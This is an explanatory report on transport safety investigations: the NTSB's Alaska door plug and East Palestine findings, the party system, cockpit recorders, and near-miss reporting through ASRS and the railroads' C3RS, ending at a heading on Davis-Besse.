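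The probable cause is Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently. That finding does not depend on the names. The instruction for the process was more than 50 pages long and contained more about when a record was not needed than about when it was. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years, and workers still removed parts without documentation.

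This explains well why such an error was likely, but it may not explain what happened on September 18. Even the least experienced door team member whom investigators interviewed had created a removal record once or twice, and understood that removing hardware generally required one. Boeing's system held 62 earlier cases of opening or removing a plug, all with the right documents, but searching it could not reveal cases that nobody had documented. The NTSB acknowledges that it could not tell whether the people who opened the plug had enough training to know why the record mattered. It also could not assess whether production pressure played a part. It had interviewed relatively few employees, and a long strike prevented a broader survey.

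The NTSB named the FAA's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Between 2018 and 2023, the FAA and Boeing dealt with 16 compliance cases involving the removal instruction. Yet when FAA inspectors audited the Renton factory in the year before the accident airplane left it, they listed 68 alleged violations and did not mention that instruction. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's systems could not identify a recurring fault. The FAA typically kept its enforcement records for only five years, so inspectors could not easily see a longer pattern. The Transportation Department's inspector general, whose own audit had begun before the accident, found similar weaknesses.

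The Board made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. The most reassuring is the Board's request that Boeing finish certifying a redesigned plug, which should work even if somebody forgets the form again. Its bolts hang on lanyards when removed, and workers cannot fit the wall panels until they engage extra catches. Most of the other recommendations to Boeing rely on better instructions, training or analysis.

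### The two-hour recorder

The cockpit voice recorder was undamaged, but it held nothing from the flight. It stored two hours of sound and kept recording over the oldest part for as long as the airplane had power. Alaska's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, if possible, but nobody did so in time. The oldest surviving sound dates from more than an hour after landing.

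The loss of the recording was limited in this case because the recording would have shown nothing about the bolts. The captain and a flight attendant had tried repeatedly to reach each other over the interphone, and the recording might have shown whether noise was the only problem or whether the equipment or training was also at fault.

The problem is much wider than this accident. In 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, and passed over two waiting airplanes before climbing away. By the time the airline realized how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach. In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders on new airplanes. It counts 22 investigations since then, including the door plug investigation, that lost useful audio in the same way. A bad crash usually cuts the power and stops the recorder, so evidence is mostly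 lost to the two-hour limit when the airplane lands safely.

International and European standards have required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large new airliners since 2021. In December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident, the FAA proposed the same requirement for new aircraft but not for existing ones, so its rule would not have covered the accident airplane. In May 2024, Congress ordered airlines to refit their existing fleets. The current deadlines come from that law and from the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

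| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of about 59,500 pounds or more, with 29 or fewer passenger seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft that must already carry a recorder | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By May 16, 2030 |

In August 2026, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* reminded operators that the 2030 deadline applies to them even without a further rule. The FAA estimates that a longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of each new aircraft, or roughly $70 million over 20 years. Despite this low cost, the change took more than seven years to go from recommendation to rule.

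Longer cockpit recordings will not help investigators when the evidence is in a factory. The NTSB did not recommend that Boeing keep security video for longer than 30 days, although the footage might have shown who opened the door plug, which dozens of witnesses could not establish.

### What the NTSB got from Boeing, and how it punished the company

The investigation had seven parties: the FAA, Alaska Airlines, Boeing, Spirit, and the unions for the pilots, flight attendants and machinists. Only Boeing had the factory's records, and its engineers knew the airplane's structure in detail. The NTSB could have subpoenaed the records, but it would still have needed people to explain how entries in one system related to entries in another. Boeing's staff also did the calculations about the plug's weight and bolts. The NTSB could check these against its own laboratory's work, which is much easier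 than doing the calculations from scratch.

The arrangement requires the company to leave public statements about the investigation to the NTSB. On June 25, 2024, Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, told reporters, "we know the move crew closed the plug," referring to the workers who prepare airplanes to leave the factory. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that Lund had released nonpublic information and speculated about the cause. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible. It had already warned Boeing in March about protecting investigative information.

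The NTSB ended Boeing's access to the information the agency was producing as it established the facts. Boeing remained a party to the investigation and still had to cooperate, but it lost its place as a party to the public hearing in August, so it could not question witnesses. The NTSB said it would subpoena Boeing's staff to appear at the hearing. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) also said the agency would give details of the releases to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating Boeing over an agreement that had let the company avoid prosecution after two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

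Newsday reported that Boeing apologized and that its shares rose by more than 2% that morning. The penalty was mild, but the hearing showed why the rule exists. Lund first repeated her belief about the move crew. After questioners took her through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug.

The timing probably made the sanction easier to impose. The NTSB's factual report on the factory records is dated July 3, 2024, six days after the letter, so investigators must already have had most of what they needed from Boeing. Shutting Boeing out in the first week of the investigation could have hurt the investigation more than the company.

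### TWA Flight 800 and the RAND study

Investigators soon find out when a party talks to reporters, but they may never find out that a party has withheld a document, because they have to know it exists before they can ask for it.

Investigators faced this difficulty after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB eventually concluded that vapor in the center fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit in wiring outside the tank. Heat was central to the case because warm fuel gives off more flammable vapor, and the 747's air-conditioning units sat under that tank. Boeing had studied overheating in the same tank on a military version of the 747 in 1980, but investigators did not get the study until 1999. A large company can fail to produce a document because someone hides it or because the people answering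 the request do not know it exists.

The long TWA investigation helped prompt the NTSB to commission an outside review from RAND, a research organization. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) examined how the agency staffed, trained and equipped its air accident investigators, and how it worked with the parties. They found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that its built-in conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or make people doubt it. They also found that poor training, equipment and facilities, and weak control of information, seriously threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations.

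These two findings are connected, because an agency short of its own specialists is less able to tell when a party's specialist is steering the investigation. RAND recommended strengthening the party process, planning staffing over the long term, modernizing investigative methods, and improving training and laboratories. It also called for a "more expansive statement of causation".

The results are mixed. The NTSB opened a training center in Virginia in 2003, and its 200-word probable cause for the Potomac collision is expansive, though RAND may not have influenced it. But staffing is still tight, as the agency's long list of unfinished investigations shows, and the main features of the party system haven't changed.

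### Should likely defendants help investigate?

Board member Todd Inman praised the "enduring value" of the party process in a statement attached to the door plug report, but he did not mention that the NTSB had excluded Boeing from much of that process.

The best argument for the party system is the companies' expertise, and the work on the plug supports it. Another argument is that the system helps get safety fixes made quickly. The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs until operators had inspected them, and Boeing worked with the FAA on the inspection instructions. By the end of January, operators had checked all but four of 171 airplanes, and none of those they checked had missing bolts. This is limited evidence for the party system, because the FAA regulates Boeing and could have demanded its help anyway. Party status matters more when a fix depends on something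 investigators have just found in the wreckage.

The objection is that the maker of a failed part can expect to be sued and may also face prosecution. Even if its engineers are honest, their managers may worry about what they write down. The company also learns the facts as they emerge, while victims' families cannot be parties and their lawyers may have to wait months for the public docket. The NTSB answers that it keeps all lawyers and claimants out of the investigation and does the analysis itself. That partly answers the objection, but the ban on claimants excludes the families altogether, while the company only has to send an engineer instead of a lawyer.

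This matters more when no one else can see the evidence. Rival parties can check each other's account of the wreckage, but they can't check a company's archives in the same way. The same difficulty arises when an AI company holds most of the evidence about its own model. The door plug case was easier than TWA 800 in this respect, because Spirit and the machinists' union both knew the Renton factory and had their own interests to defend, and the dispute over the rivets was recorded in messages. In the TWA investigation, no party except Boeing was likely to know about a 1980 study of a military airplane.

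If the manufacturers were removed from investigations, they would still hold the archives and would have less reason to volunteer anything. Giving families a technical representative would be more promising. An independent engineer, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the companies' engineers, could ask for documents that no company wants to mention. The NTSB would have to find a way to keep what that engineer learned out of the families' lawsuits, but it already faces the same problem with the engineers Boeing sends.

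## Near-miss reporting after TWA Flight 514

The NTSB does most of its work after an accident, but sometimes another crew has already survived the same mistake. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and landed safely. United warned only its own pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which people in aviation report near misses and hazards confidentially.

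### A misunderstood clearance

Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was bound for Washington National Airport but diverted to Dulles because of strong crosswinds. The controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport, and set no minimum altitude for the way in. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude on the side view of his approach chart. That altitude was safe only after the airplane had passed Round Hill, a point closer to the airport. The airplane hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles.

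According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were clear of all obstacles. The controller considered the pilots to be navigating for themselves and therefore responsible for staying above the terrain. The captain noticed that the chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route to Round Hill, but he decided it did not apply because he was on a different route. About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked the controller what altitude was safe, and landed without trouble.

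In October, the United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, and realized it only when they went over the chart after landing. They reported it through a program United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. A company representative contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The company saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own.

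NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) presents the accident as a failure to share information, since no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. The FAA had also known about the ambiguity for years. The Air Force questioned the FAA's procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. A reporting system could have warned the crew of Flight 514, but it would have given the FAA little information beyond what TWA had already sent.

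The Board split three to two on the probable cause. The majority cited the crew's decision to descend, which it attributed to unclear air traffic procedures, and listed the FAA's slowness to act as a contributing factor. The two dissenters cited both the controller's failure to give an altitude restriction and the pilot's failure to keep to the charted minimum altitude or ask for clarification. The Board also regretted that the October incident had not been reported and investigated more widely. Witnesses at its hearing had testified that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

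### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started a reporting program in the spring of 1975, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so pilots who reported their mistakes would be admitting them to the agency that could punish them. The FAA recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. In August 1975, the FAA and NASA agreed that NASA, the space agency, would collect and analyze the reports. NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

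Anyone may file a report. Most come from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. Drone operators have their own form. Companies can also forward copies of reports from their internal systems.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023, two analysts then screen each report within five working days. The analysts, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, may phone the reporter to clear something up. They combine reports about the same event into one record, classify all reports broadly, and select some for detailed coding and entry in a public database.

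The form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. Staff remove anything else that might identify the people involved, and eventually destroy the original report. The reporter is then the only person with proof of having filed it. The FAA has promised not to ask for identities, and its current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

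### Limited immunity

The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It can still learn of a violation in another way, for instance from radar data. In that case it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
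- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned strip supplies that proof. Air traffic controllers come under a separate program with its own terms.

Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still on them. These exclusions keep the protection narrow enough for a regulator to accept. The FAA gives up a penalty for an honest mistake that hurt nobody, and may learn about a hazard it would otherwise have missed.

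### Alerts

When a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, analysts alert whoever can fix it, without naming anyone. NASA issued 36 of these alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. It has issued more than 8,150 since 1976.

Recipients of an alert do not have to act on it. Billings, of NASA's Ames Research Center, counted 130 alert bulletins in the system's first quarter. Recipients had replied to 108 of them and were taking action on 70. NASA's more recent examples of success are modest, inexpensive fixes that one office can make. After an alert about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said the area met the standards but it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern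 and promised to correct them.

NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymous reports and conducts studies for other agencies. It says the ASRS contributed considerably to a 1981 rule that bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### The railroads' version

Several other industries have copied the ASRS, and nuclear plants have their own system for sharing operating experience. The copy whose effects have been measured best is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began testing it in 2007. Accidents caused by human error had stopped declining, and the FRA's accident records described what had happened but not why.

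Near-miss reporting was difficult to introduce on railroads. Under a 1908 law, injured railroad workers get compensation only if they prove that their employer was negligent, and the amount depends on how the blame is divided. That gives both sides a financial reason not to speak frankly. Managers had also long disciplined workers for breaking rules.

A C3RS report goes to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names before the report goes to a peer review team at the railroad where the event happened. The team includes people from management, the unions and the FRA who know the track. They look for causes and recommend fixes to senior managers. Workers get protection from discipline, in some cases even for events their managers already know about, such as driving a train through a wrongly set switch.

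Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied four pilot sites: Union Pacific around North Platte, Nebraska; Canadian Pacific around Chicago; New Jersey Transit; and Amtrak. They collected five years of data at each site from interviews, surveys, company records and the close-call reports, and compared conditions before and during the program.

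| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Derailments | Down 20–41% at three sites, though not every decrease was statistically significant |
| Injuries | Down at one site |
| Disciplinary hearings | Down at two sites |
| Safety culture | Better at all four sites |

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that C3RS caused the improvements. Sites weren't randomly assigned to the program, and other things can change at a railroad in five years. At one site, the decrease in derailments was for periods when workers used the system heavily. Hearings may have dropped partly because the program protects people from discipline if they report. The Transportation Department's Volpe research center ran the pilots and also led the evaluation, though with separate teams.

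Keeping railroads in the program proved harder. By 2019 it had eight, including only two of the original four, and none was a dedicated freight railroad. In March 2023 all the Class I freight railroads, the largest ones, committed to joining. One began with a pilot for engineers and conductors at three terminals, according to the FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). The evaluators heard that workers doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline. The pilot was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Many reports had too little detail to analyze easily. The railroad later extended the pilot to about 18 months, but the FRA's original trial had run for five years, partly because trust takes time to build.

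### The Veterans Affairs version

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals nationwide, agreed with NASA in 2000 to set up a Patient Safety Reporting System modeled on the ASRS. Hospital staff could send NASA a confidential account of an error or a close call, and NASA would remove the names and pass on the lesson. The department already had its own reporting system, so NASA's was useful mainly to people who did not want to use that one. The NASA system has since closed.

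### Counts are not rates

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began. It now generally receives more than 10,000, although the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. The total has passed 2.3 million. Reports have increased because more people know about the system, filing is easier, and airlines send in reports in bulk, not because flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

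Smaller changes in the number of reports are harder to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting program for charter and business operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists safer flying, the season and a drop in participation as possible explanations. The foundation cannot calculate a rate because a voluntary system does not show how many reportable events occurred, including those that nobody reported.

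The mix of reports can mislead too. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the ASRS reports in February 2026, and controllers sent 3%. Pilots far outnumber controllers, and controllers have their own program, so these shares don't show how often each group sees hazards. The waiver probably skews the mix further, because pilots who may have broken a rule have a stronger reason to file within 10 days than pilots who have only noticed a badly lit taxiway.

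People also have to notice a near miss before they can report it. The United crew might never have known about theirs if they hadn't looked at the chart again. Before the Potomac collision, helicopter crews who had set off warnings in airliners often did not know it. Regulators therefore need automatic records from radar and cockpit equipment, which can catch such events and come closer to showing how often they happen, but they still need reports to learn what a crew was thinking.

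Each report is also one person's account, and NASA does not verify it, according to the agency's *ASRS Database Online*. Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, investigators cannot go back to the reporter with new questions. This privacy encourages people to report, but it also makes a report much weaker evidence than an NTSB interview, so a report is better used as a reason to investigate.

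### Who acts on a report?

NASA has no direct authority to fix anything, which helps people trust it but means that someone else must act on every alert. The railroads' peer review teams are closer to the people in charge, but their fixes can be limited to one location. In the freight pilot, one team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider fix. The FRA suggests that the team may have lacked either the authority to make one or enough knowledge of the rest of the railroad. United had likewise warned only its own crews in 1974, and the team's reporting system was designed to prevent warnings from being confined in this way.

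The FRA recommends that a railroad's central safety department look for local problems that may exist elsewhere. That seems right if the department can get other managers to spend money. At Reagan National, the FAA had the reports and the authority to move the helicopter route but didn't move it.

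## The East Palestine derailment and rail investigation

On the evening of February 3, 2023, a trackside detector in Ohio alerted the railroad Norfolk Southern to an overheating wheel bearing on a freight train. Nobody noticed the alert, and about 40 minutes later the train derailed in East Palestine, a small town near the Pennsylvania border.

Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 hazardous-materials tank cars, and a fire broke out. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes. Three days later, a contractor blew open five cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas used to make plastic, and burned the contents. Nobody died, though the railroad later reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes. By the summer of 2024, the railroad had recorded more than $1.6 billion in charges from the derailment, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues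 in Norfolk Southern’s Ohio derailment* (2024).

### The bearing and the alarms

A roller bearing lets a railcar's axle turn freely. If its inner parts start to rub, friction heats them and breaks down the grease. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle inside it fails, and the car drops. Railroads therefore place infrared detectors beside the track to measure how much hotter each bearing is than the surrounding air. A healthy bearing is usually 20–25°F hotter.

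The bearing that failed was on the 23rd car, a hopper. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) gives the bearing's temperature at the last 11 detectors and what two security cameras near the track recorded.

| Time (p.m.) | Place | Degrees above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–7:13 | Eight detectors, LaCarne to Rootstown | 21–44°F | No alert |
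| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F | Low-priority alert to the railroad's monitoring desk; a camera films fire and sparks |
| 8:46 | New Waterford | No detector | A camera films the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew and the desk |
| 8:54 | East Palestine | | The train derails |

Norfolk Southern's system warned a train's crew directly only when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. It alerted only the monitoring desk in three less serious cases: a reading between 170°F and 200°F, a bearing 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of its axle, or a sharp or steady rise from one detector to the next. The Salem reading fell into the last category because it showed a sharp rise from the previous detector.

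One analyst per 12-hour shift staffed the desk from home and watched the whole network. That evening the analyst was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains and missed the Salem alert. Noticing it might not have helped, because the procedures required the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations center, but set no time limit and did not require the train to stop.

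The crew heard an alarm about a minute before the derailment, when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. Cab recordings confirmed that the crew was alert and responded properly.

Whether a lower alarm threshold would have stopped the train depends on how low it was set. In March 2023 the largest freight railroads agreed to stop and inspect any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature. That rule would not have stopped this train at Salem, where the reading was 103°F above air temperature. The detectors measure the bearing's surface, and the fire on the video suggests that the damage inside was much worse than the reading indicated. A rule to stop after any sudden rise might have worked, but it would also have stopped more healthy trains. Another detector in the 19 miles between Salem and East Palestine might also have worked.

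### The decision to burn the vinyl chloride

None of the five vinyl chloride cars broke open in the derailment. The fire heated four of them, and they released gas through their pressure relief devices until the afternoon of February 4. Norfolk Southern and its contractors told the incident commander, the local fire chief, that the vinyl chloride in one of the cars was polymerizing, a reaction in which the molecules link into long chains and give off heat. In a closed tank, the heat can speed up the reaction until the tank bursts.

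The commander widened the evacuation zone and approved a "vent and burn" of all five cars. In this procedure, small charges blow a hole in the top of each car to relieve the pressure and another in the bottom to drain the liquid into a pit, where it burns. The contractor set off the charges at 4:37 p.m. on February 6.

The NTSB concluded that the cars had not been in danger of bursting from polymerization. A runaway reaction should have made a tank steadily hotter, but temperature readings before the burn showed the warmest car cooling. The relief devices had also been inactive for two days. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributed the commander's decision to incomplete and misleading information from the railroad's officials and contractors.

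Experts from Oxy Vinyls, which made and shipped the chemical, had told the railroad's contractors that they did not believe polymerization was occurring. The contractors disagreed, and neither they nor the railroad passed the advice on to the commander, who made the decision without knowing that the people who knew the chemical best saw no need for it.

Oxy Vinyls also bears some responsibility, because its safety data sheet, the standard hazard document for a chemical, warned that heat could cause polymerization. This made the contractors' fear seem more justified than it was. The NTSB listed misleading written hazard information among the safety issues and made recommendations to Oxy Vinyls and to the Chlorine Institute, a trade association that publishes guidance on vinyl chloride.

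Norfolk Southern called the burn "the only option to protect the community" and said that several factors had pointed to a possible uncontrolled explosion, according to Inside Climate News' *NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff*. This defense has some merit, because a commander who fears an explosion can't wait for certainty, but it would be more persuasive if the commander had heard both opinions and chosen the cautious one.

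### The chair's accusations

The Board met at East Palestine's high school on June 25, 2024, to vote on the report. In her closing remarks, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called Norfolk Southern's abuse of the party process "unprecedented and reprehensible". According to the magazine Trains (2024), she said the railroad had repeatedly delayed or failed to hand over important information and had run a separate investigation in violation of NTSB rules. *NTSB says Norfolk Southern threatened agency during derailment probe* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that she also accused the company of threatening the agency and trying to manufacture evidence, and said she had twice had to warn it of subpoenas.

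These accusations were Homendy's own and were not among the findings the Board voted on. If they are true, the railroad had the same conflict of interest as Boeing and acted on it far more aggressively. Yet the NTSB punished Boeing that same week for remarks to reporters, while Homendy accused Norfolk Southern when the derailment investigation was over and expelling the company would have achieved little. Two weeks later, the railroad's top executives met Homendy and committed to addressing the recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After scathing NTSB hearing, Norfolk Southern pledges to improve safety*.

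### Two federal investigations

In rail, unlike in aviation, the NTSB investigates only the more significant accidents. The FRA, the rail regulator, investigates accidents under its own legal authority, including some that the NTSB also investigates. At East Palestine, the FRA supported the NTSB's work and conducted a separate investigation, publishing its report on July 19, 2024, a week after the NTSB's. Federal law bars the use of FRA accident reports in suits for damages, much as it does for NTSB reports.

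The FRA states its own "probable cause", although the NTSB makes the official determination. Both agencies attributed the derailment to the failed bearing and partly blamed the accident's severity on the DOT-111, an older type of tank car with little protection. One of these cars, carrying the flammable liquid butyl acrylate, was punctured, and the burning liquid heated the vinyl chloride cars.

They differed on the rest. The Federal Railroad Administration said that the monitoring desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the derailment. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release* lists neither as a cause or contributing factor. Its contributing factors concern what made the fire, the chemical release and people's exposure worse, including the misinformation about the burn, the railroad's delay in telling responders what the train was carrying,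 and Ohio's weak training requirements for volunteer firefighters. The NTSB did treat the failure to diagnose the hot bearing in time as a safety issue, but its statement of cause mentions the overheated bearing and not the alert the railroad had received. This is close to the narrow kind of cause that Leveson objects to.

The FRA's report is narrower in other ways. It states that the FRA took no part in the decision to burn the vinyl chloride, and does not assess whether the burn was necessary. It also concludes that the detectors worked as designed and did not contribute to the accident. This is true of the equipment, which passed its calibration tests, but the conclusion leaves open whether the design was good enough. The railroad had set its own alarm levels and decided how its staff should respond to alarms because the FRA did not regulate such detectors, and the FRA was badly placed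 to ask whether it should have.

### Recorders on freight trains

Investigators had cab recordings because Norfolk Southern had chosen to install the equipment. Federal rules did not require sound or video recorders on freight locomotives. After two freight trains collided near Carey, Ohio, in 2019, the NTSB could not determine what one engineer had been doing because there was no recording from inside the cab.

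Some of the East Palestine video was lost as well. The railroad removed the recorder two days after the derailment and gave its data to the NTSB. On February 15 the NTSB asked for more video, from when the train passed the last four detectors. By then the locomotives were back in service and had recorded over it. This broke no FRA regulation. In July 2023 the FRA wrote to the largest railroads, saying it expected them to preserve recordings until federal agencies had reviewed them.

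### The recommendations so far

The NTSB issued 34 new recommendations. In several, it asked the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates hazardous cargo, to change the rules on tank cars. Under the current definition, a "high-hazard flammable train" must have at least 20 loaded cars of flammable liquid in a row, or 35 in total. The East Palestine train had 17 loaded hazardous-materials cars, and its vinyl chloride didn't count because it was a gas. The extra restrictions on high-hazard trains therefore didn't apply to it, although such trains commonly used its route.

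The statuses below come mainly from NTSB's *East Palestine Safety Recommendations* (2025) and from Norfolk Southern (2026).

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Require hazard placards that stay legible in a fire | PHMSA | Open in February 2025; PHMSA was studying engraved metal |
| Require sound and video recorders in locomotive cabs | Transportation Department | Open in February 2025, with no response yet |
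| Retire DOT-111 cars from flammable-liquid service sooner, and widen the definition of a high-hazard train | PHMSA, with new legislation if needed | Congress had passed no rail safety reform by March 2026 |
| Give responders immediate, accurate information about a train's cargo (first issued in 2007) | PHMSA | Closed as acceptable in 2024 |
| All new recommendations to the railroad | Norfolk Southern | Fulfilled by January 2026, according to the company |

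Firefighters could not get the cargo list and had hoped to read the placards instead, but the fire had destroyed them. The firefighters kept working close to the wreck until the railroad's staff and contractors told them to move back.

Norfolk Southern has done better than the government on this list, perhaps because it could change its own practices without a new rule or law. It also had more public trust to rebuild. Across all its rail investigations, the NTSB had closed 116 recommendations to the FRA as unacceptable by July 2024, according to its *Examining the state of rail safety* (2024).

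A bill in Congress, the Railway Safety Act of 2026, would add safety checks and require at least two crew members on a train (Spence, *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety*, 2026). A separate transportation bill containing some of the NTSB's recommendations passed a House committee by 62 to 2 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*, 2026). The industry argues that the legislation goes well beyond the causes of the derailment. That objection has some merit on crew size, because the East Palestine train had three people aboard and they did nothing wrong. It is much weaker for tank cars, because a similar accident happened in North Dakota in July 2024, when a train with DOT-111s among its tank cars derailed. Burning methanol heated cars of anhydrous ammonia, a poisonous gas, until they released it, in much the same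 sequence as at East Palestine.

### Fifty years to automatic braking

Three years is a short time in rail safety. In August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, after one crew failed to stop where it should have let the other train pass. The collision killed four people and injured 43, according to the NTSB. In 1970 the agency first recommended a system that would stop a train automatically when its crew did not.

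The modern version is positive train control. A computer on the locomotive receives the train's position, the speed limits and the signals ahead, works out when the train must start braking, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. It is meant to prevent collisions, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set switch. It would not have helped at East Palestine because it does not detect a failing bearing.

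The NTSB put positive train control on its first "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements in 1990, but the railroads mostly did not install it. On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people. About five weeks later, a new law required positive train control on the main passenger routes and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals.

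The law gave railroads until December 2015 to install positive train control. Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed railroads that met certain conditions until the end of 2020. They finished on December 29, 2020, according to Government Technology. By then the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, Safety+Health reported.

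Fifty years somewhat overstates the delay, because today's system relies on satellite positioning and digital radio, which railroads could not have bought in 1970. Cost was also a serious obstacle. In 2010 the FRA estimated that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. The 305 deaths average about six a year, and a regulator that has to weigh costs against benefits would have struggled to justify requiring the system. The NTSB doesn't make that calculation, so it could keep recommending the system until a crash built political support for it. The NTSB probably deserves credit for having a remedy ready, but the Chatsworth crash seems to be why Congress acted when it did.

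In January 2021 the NTSB said it would close three of its recommendations on train control as "acceptable action" (NTSB, 2021). One arose from a 2005 collision in Mississippi that killed four crew members.

### Britain's rail investigators

On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside London's Paddington station, and hit an express, killing 31 people. At the time, Britain's Railway Inspectorate both enforced safety rules and investigated accidents, the same combination of jobs that had led Congress to separate the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended an independent investigator. Parliament provided for one in 2003, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in October 2005.

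Like the NTSB, the branch does not assign blame or prosecute. It must investigate collisions and derailments that kill someone, seriously injure at least five people or cause extensive damage, and it can also investigate less serious events, including near misses. It has no party system. Its own inspectors gather the evidence, and the companies supply information and comment on a draft. This keeps likely defendants further from the investigation but requires more in-house expertise.

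Britain also got automatic braking sooner by choosing a simpler system. By the end of 2003, its railways had installed it at the riskier locations, where it brakes trains that pass red signals but cannot stop every fast train in time.

The British branch usually addresses its recommendations to the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, which passes them to the companies and must report back, normally within a year, on what the companies have done. The NTSB has to follow up on its own recommendations. The British arrangement gives that job to a body that can enforce safety law, but it is less useful when the regulator's own work is at fault.

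## Three failures at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

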